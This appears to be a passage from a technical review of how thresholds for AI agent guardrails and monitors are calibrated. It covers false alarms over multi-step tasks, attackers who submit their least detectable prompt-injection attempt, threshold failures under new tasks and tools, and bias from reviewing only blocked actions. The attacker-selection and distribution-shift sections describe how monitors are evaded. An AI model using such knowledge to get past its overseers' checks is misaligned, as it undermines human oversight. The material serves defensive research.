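The same arithmetic applies to harmless tasks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, considers a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. If the false alarms are independent across steps, the monitor interrupts 22.6% of harmless five-step tasks, 40.1% of ten-step tasks and 64.2% of twenty-step tasks. If they are not independent, the figure for ten-step tasks can range from 5%, when the same tasks are flagged at every step, to 50%, when no task is flagged more than once. More data on single steps cannot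 show where in this range the true figure lies.

The guardrail in the running example does much worse. Without noise, it blocks 17% of harmless actions, so a task with ten independent harmless actions finishes without a block only 15% of the time.

An operator who wants to interrupt at most 5% of ten-step tasks could set a limit of 0.5% per step. That works however the false alarms are related, but it is ten times too strict if they always occur together. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids having to guess how they are related. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this for the output of a language model. They count a safe sequence as one false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, which is equivalent to calibrating on the riskiest step of each sequence. On step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, the resulting thresholds kept false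 alarms within the chosen limits for both models they tested. These thresholds also flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than more elaborate monitors did.

A violation budget of 2% per action allows an average of 0.2 violations per ten-action task, so up to 20% of tasks could contain one. If the operator has promised that at most 2% of *tasks* will go wrong, the calibration examples have to be tasks, as they are for Opoku and Banahene. They show that when each step either fails or doesn't, a run's failure rate lies between the failure rate of its worst step and the sum of all its steps' failure rates.

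Counting steps as separate examples also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose 50 runs supply ten arguments each, and the guardrail allows no violation among the 500. If the arguments were independent, the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound on the violation rate would be 0.6%. If the ten arguments in a run always share the same outcome, there are only 50 independent observations and the bound is 5.8%. In between, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size as

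n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of arguments per run and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 500 arguments carry as much information as about 91 independent ones.

### Attackers who choose what to submit

Random noise is as likely to raise a violation's score as to lower it. An attacker who prepares several attacks and submits the one that looks safest selects for errors that lower the score. In the running example, the lowest-scoring of five independent attacks has an average score of 1.84, compared with 3 for a single attack, and its pass rate at the threshold of 0.946 is 9.6% instead of 2%.

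The formula is the same as for repeated tries, but the attacker can do the search before submitting anything to the guardrail. In that case, limiting attempts or storing the score does not help, and neither does averaging several runs of the detector if it consistently scores the chosen attack too low.

Rahman and colleagues tested an attacker who starts with several candidate attacks, all of types missing from the calibration data, and picks the least detectable one that succeeds. With a 2% budget, the violation rate for destination arguments was 3.6% to 6.5% under their frozen single threshold and 0% under per-role thresholds. The plotted results cover only GPT-4o-mini.

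Part of the increase comes from the novelty of the attacks rather than from selection. The single threshold let through 10% of violations from the familiar kind of attack and 21% to 44% of those from unfamiliar kinds. Rahman and colleagues do not separate the two effects. They describe the single threshold as frozen but do not say whether they recalibrated the per-role thresholds for this test, so the comparison may favour the per-role thresholds.

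The 0% result is not a guarantee, because calibration assumes that later violations resemble earlier ones, and an attacker who can see or guess the scores has an incentive to craft violations that don't. Per-role thresholds did well here because they are stricter for destinations, which leaves an attacker less room below the threshold. An attacker with more candidates might still find one that passes.

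A fixed threshold can fail when the kind of attack changes, even if the attacker doesn't search for inputs that get past it. Rahman and colleagues also set a single threshold on ordinary attacks and applied it unchanged to the attacks for which their similarity score ranks violations worse than chance. The average violation rate rose to 4.8%, and the worst case was 60%.

An operator can calibrate on attacks that testers have selected in the same way. In the running example, holding the pass rate at 2% against the best of five candidates lowers the threshold from 0.946 to 0.35 and the share of harmless actions allowed from 83% to 64%. Against the best of ten, that share falls to 55%. The guarantee then covers attackers who search about as hard as the testers did.

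### New tasks, templates and tools

Thresholds also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. Two studies from late 2026 measured this for false alarms. In both, the error budget limits how many harmless cases the monitor flags rather than how many violations it misses, but the threshold still comes from a count on old examples.

Gao's three monitors predicted whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out an attacker's goal in AgentDojo. Each examined the agent's first request after the agent had read an injected tool result. One used the visible text, one used the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing the text), and one combined the two. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task under the same attack, and flagging any attempt in which the agent behaved safely counted as a false alarm.

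The number of independent harmless cases, m, limits what such a monitor can certify. If the threshold is the highest harmless score in the calibration set, a limit of α holds with 95% confidence when

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05.

A 5% limit therefore needs at least 59 cases, and a 10% limit at least 29. Gao had 100 cases for AgentDojo but only 23 for a second experiment, in which an agent used a web browser. With so few cases, no threshold qualified, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count the monitor's false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

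In AgentDojo, the thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% for the activation monitor (14 of 75 harmless test cases) and 20.0% for each of the other two (15 of 75). If the calibration and test cases were independent draws from one distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.17%.

None of the user tasks in the test set appeared in the calibration set, but the agent, the attack and the sampling settings stayed the same. Score noise cannot explain the excess, because the agent's random variation between attempts affected both sets equally and the calibration scores already included it. The same procedure kept the activation monitor's false-alarm rate within a 10% limit on two other datasets, at 2.0% and 8.7%.

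However, the probability of 0.17% probably overstates the evidence. AgentDojo pairs each user task with about six attackers' goals on average, so the 119 test cases may cover only about twenty user tasks. If cases from the same task tend to raise false alarms together, an unlucky draw of tasks is more likely than calculated. When Gao recalculated the rates using only the first one, three or five attempts per case, with a new threshold each time, the text monitor and the combined monitor had false-alarm rates of 9% to 13%. The large excess appeared only with all ten attempts.

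Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a larger failure in a classifier that measures how much an agent's email reply overlaps with the emails it has retrieved. High overlap is meant to show that the agent is passing on an injected instruction. Xiao set the threshold using 192 legitimate replies, aiming for a false alert rate below 2%, and the classifier flagged none of them. When the models answered new requests, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from gpt-6-luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from gpt-6.1-sol (35.9%).

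Both the wording of the requests and the format of the source emails had changed, and Xiao points out that the experiment cannot separate their effects. Noise in the score cannot explain the result, because the classifier is a fixed formula that always gives the same texts the same score. The classifier responds to copying, which users sometimes request. At its default threshold, nearly all false alerts were on replies to requests to quote an email or reuse a template. In an earlier test where calibration and test requests shared templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alerts.

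The 192 replies in each set came from only 24 request templates, with eight replies each. The 69 alerts for gpt-6.1-sol must therefore involve at least nine test templates, and the 15 for gpt-6-luna at least two. No calibration reply reached the threshold, so each of these templates produced a higher score than any calibration template did. If the two sets of templates were interchangeable, at least two such templates would appear about a quarter of the time, but nine or more would appear at most about once in a thousand times. The gpt-6-luna result could therefore be bad luck with a small number of templates, but the gpt-6.1-sol result almost certainly reflects a real change.

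Raising the threshold also removed most of the classifier's value. With gpt-6-luna, 19 replies carried an instruction that two later agents followed. The classifier caught 11 of these replies at the default threshold and one at the calibrated threshold.

Rahman and colleagues' test on unfamiliar tools had better results. Conformal per-role thresholds stayed within budget in all 24 combinations, and the fixed single threshold did so in 14. The tools, argument names and environment all differed from those in the calibration data. The scoring formula was the same, but it compared new kinds of values with new kinds of text, which can shift all of a tool's scores in the same direction.

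The paper states that the original certificate does not extend to new tools, so the results are evidence only about the four settings tested. If the 24 combinations of model and tool set were independent trials, 24 successes would put the failure rate below about 12% with 95% confidence. But all six models faced the same four sets of tools, so counting each set once gives four successes and an upper bound of 53%. The per-role thresholds were also much stricter than the single threshold, which left room for the scores to shift.

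The total variation bound covers all of these changes, but it is rarely tight enough to help. Giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones is another option, but it leaves less evidence. Opoku and Banahene measure what remains with

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If 20 of 500 runs share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 20, which is too few for a 2% budget. The operator then needs labels from the new conditions.

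### Labels that exist only for reviewed actions

New labels usually come from cases people had a reason to check. For example, a person may review the actions a guardrail blocks, while nobody checks the ones it allows unless something goes wrong. Recalibrating on such labels can loosen the threshold without limit.

Suppose a person reviews every blocked action and no allowed ones, and the operator regularly recalibrates the threshold on the latest labelled violations so that 2% of them would pass. In the running example, the threshold starts at 0.946 and 2% of all violations pass. The newly labelled violations all score above 0.946, so the first recalibration raises the threshold to about 1.25, and the true pass rate rises to 4.0%. Each further round lets through another 2% of the violations that the guardrail was still catching. After nine rounds in total, the true pass rate is 1 − 0.98¹⁰,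 or 18.3%, but the pass rate measured on the labelled violations is still 2%.

Treating unreviewed actions as clean has the same result. It is an extreme case of a labeller sharing the detector's blind spots, because the labels miss every violation the detector missed.

More reviews of the same kind do not help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that when past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, even unlimited data can leave the risk unknown. The paper uses loan records to study the average of a predictor's worst losses, but the same reasoning applies to violation rates. Suppose a guardrail allows 1,000 similar actions, and a reviewer checks 200 and finds ten violations. The other 800 could contain any number of violations, so the true share is anywhere from 1% to 81%.

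To narrow the range, Mansouri assumes a limit Γ on the factor by which the odds of an outcome can differ between seen and unseen cases with the same recorded features. With Γ = 2, the 5% rate among the reviewed actions implies a rate between 2.6% and 9.5% among the unreviewed ones, and between 3.1% and 8.6% overall. The operator has to justify Γ from outside knowledge, because the reviewed labels contain no information about it.

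The alternative is to check some of the hidden cases. Mansouri ranks them by how much uncertainty each label would remove per unit of cost. In tests on loans with known outcomes, revealing about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. When the budget is on the violation rate, the ranking gives no priority to blocked actions, because they add nothing to that rate whatever their labels. The effort should go to the allowed actions whose status is most uncertain. The gain depends on the chosen Γ, and if Γ is too small, the narrower range can exclude the true rate.

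A random sample of allowed actions requires no such assumption. If the operator reviews all blocked actions and a random 1% of allowed ones, counting each reviewed allowed action 100 times gives an unbiased estimate of the number of violations at every threshold. However, this method can require a lot of reviewing. In the running example with 10% violations, only about 0.27% of allowed actions are violations, so 1,000 random reviews would find two or three.
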